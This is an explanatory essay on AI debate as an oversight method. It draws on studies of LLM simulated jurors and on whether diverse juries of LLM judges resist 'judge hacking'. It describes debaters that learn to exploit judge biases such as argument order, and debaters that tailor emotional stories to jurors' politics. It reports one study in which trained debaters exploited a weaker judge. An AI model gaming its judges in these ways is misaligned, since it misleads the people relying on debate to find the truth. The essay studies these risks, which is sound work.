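On contested questions, debaters have more room to appeal to sympathy or group loyalty. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested such appeals on simulated jurors in criminal trials. GPT-5.4 wrote the 500 fictional cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. In one, a woman has stabbed her partner after weeks of threats. Each case has two versions of the defendant, one who fits a stereotype and one who contradicts it. Twenty models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, played 12 juror profiles ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

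Every juror decided each case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences in which the defendant explained what happened, expressed remorse or asked for understanding. A lawyer's scale converted the verdicts into numbers, from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the most serious crime. The jurors decided alone and never produced a group verdict.

Depending on the model, between 68% and 86% of decisions stayed the same after the defendant's statement. Fifteen of the 20 models gave harsher verdicts on average after the statement. The average changes were small, from a fall of 0.55 points for Gemini 3 Flash to a rise of 0.59 for Qwen3. Some jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt, and others treated a moving speech as an attempt to distract them from the evidence. A few of the changes may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

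To find out which appeals worked, Wu fitted this equation for each model:

*fall in severity = α + β₁ × emotion + β₂ × remorse + β₃ × fit*

The lawyer rated emotion and remorse from 1 to 5. Fit is the juror's ideology score multiplied by a score for how much the defendant's background appeals to liberals or conservatives. Both scores range from −5 to 5. A juror at −3 has a fit of 12 with a defendant at −4 and a fit of −12 with a defendant at +4. The equation first puts all three factors on a common scale so that their effects are comparable.

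The fit between a juror's politics and the defendant's background had the most consistent effect. In a large majority of models, statements worked better on jurors whose politics matched, and no model showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Emotional force helped with some models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, and backfired with others, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Remorse made no clear difference for half of the models. One juror played by GPT-5 mini said that "as a mother" she felt deep compassion for the defendant.

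Wu points out that human jurors show similar favouritism towards people like themselves. But the experiment, while good evidence about what sways simulated jurors, is much weaker evidence about what sways people, because GPT-5.4 wrote the jurors, the defendants and the statements. It also supplied the scores for which backgrounds appeal to whom, which a sociologist then checked. A model that has learned stereotypes about liberals and conservatives would produce this pattern even if real jurors were more complicated.

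A DACA debater who knew the jurors' personas could tailor its speech to them. For a conservative juror, the yes side might describe a young immigrant who served in the army and runs a small business, without changing any facts about the policy. The opponent could do the same, which isn't possible when jurors hear only a defendant's statement. In the COVID-19 debates with human judges, GPT-4o mostly argued from conflicting evidence and rarely used stories or empathy. But those debaters had no description of the judge and hadn't been trained to win. Training that rewarded winning might have taught them to use whatever persuaded the judge.

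### Can a jury make debaters honest?

Debate is supposed to give AI systems a reason to tell the truth, but a judge with a predictable weakness removes that reason. If a judge favours the first argument it reads, or any argument with many citations, a system trained to win debates will learn to go first or cite heavily, which researchers call judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

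To fool a jury, a trick has to work on most of the jurors at once. Suppose a trick fools any given juror 30% of the time. If seven jurors have unrelated weaknesses, it fools at least four of them only about 13% of the time. If they share the same weakness, it fools the majority 30% of the time, and the jury offers no more protection than a single judge.

Training makes the problem harder because a debater can keep searching for tricks that work. If it tries ten unrelated tricks of this kind, the chance that at least one fools a majority of the seven judges is about 74%. That is better than the 97% for a single judge, but the jury may only delay the problem. Security depends on the most misleading argument a debater could find, so an average score on ordinary debates is a poor measure of it.

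D3 offers some support for the idea. It repeated each comparison with the two answers in the opposite order. A single juror without a persona gave the same verdict both times in 81.7% of cases, compared with 90.1% for five jurors without personas and 94.8% for five with personas. The order of the answers therefore affected the jury less, but most of the improvement came from using five copies of one model with the same instructions. Voting can average out random variation among the copies, but it would not remove a bias they all share.

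Some models have biases of that sort. With no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B judged 83.3% of the debates correctly when the true side's argument came first, and 42.4% when it came last. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. A jury of a hundred copies of Llama would have the same bias as a single copy, so a debater could win just by going first. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order, so mixing models could help. Showing half the jurors each debate with the arguments in reverse order would also help.

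In Carro and colleagues' study, when the jurors shared a model and most shared a mistaken belief, majority voting preserved the error and adding jurors didn't remove it, as Voudouris and colleagues had predicted. Jurors in a correct minority held out better in diverse panels, and those in a mistaken minority gave way more often. Even a diverse panel offers less protection against error than its size suggests, because different models make many of the same mistakes, so few of their votes are independent.

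The debaters in these experiments were prompted rather than trained against the jury, so none of this is a direct test. Carro and colleagues mention two 2026 studies that did train debaters. In one, Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on maths problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less exploitation of flawed rewards than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. A proper test would train one set of debaters against a single judge and another against a diverse jury, then have both argue before jurors not used in training either set.

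On a contested question, even that test would be hard to interpret. A debater on the losing side of a DACA jury split seven to five needs to win over only two of the seven, and will concentrate on the two who are easiest to persuade. Persuading them with a false claim about wages would be exploiting the jury. But if the debater persuades them with the story of the young veteran, some people would call that manipulation, while others would say the jurors had finally considered someone they had overlooked.
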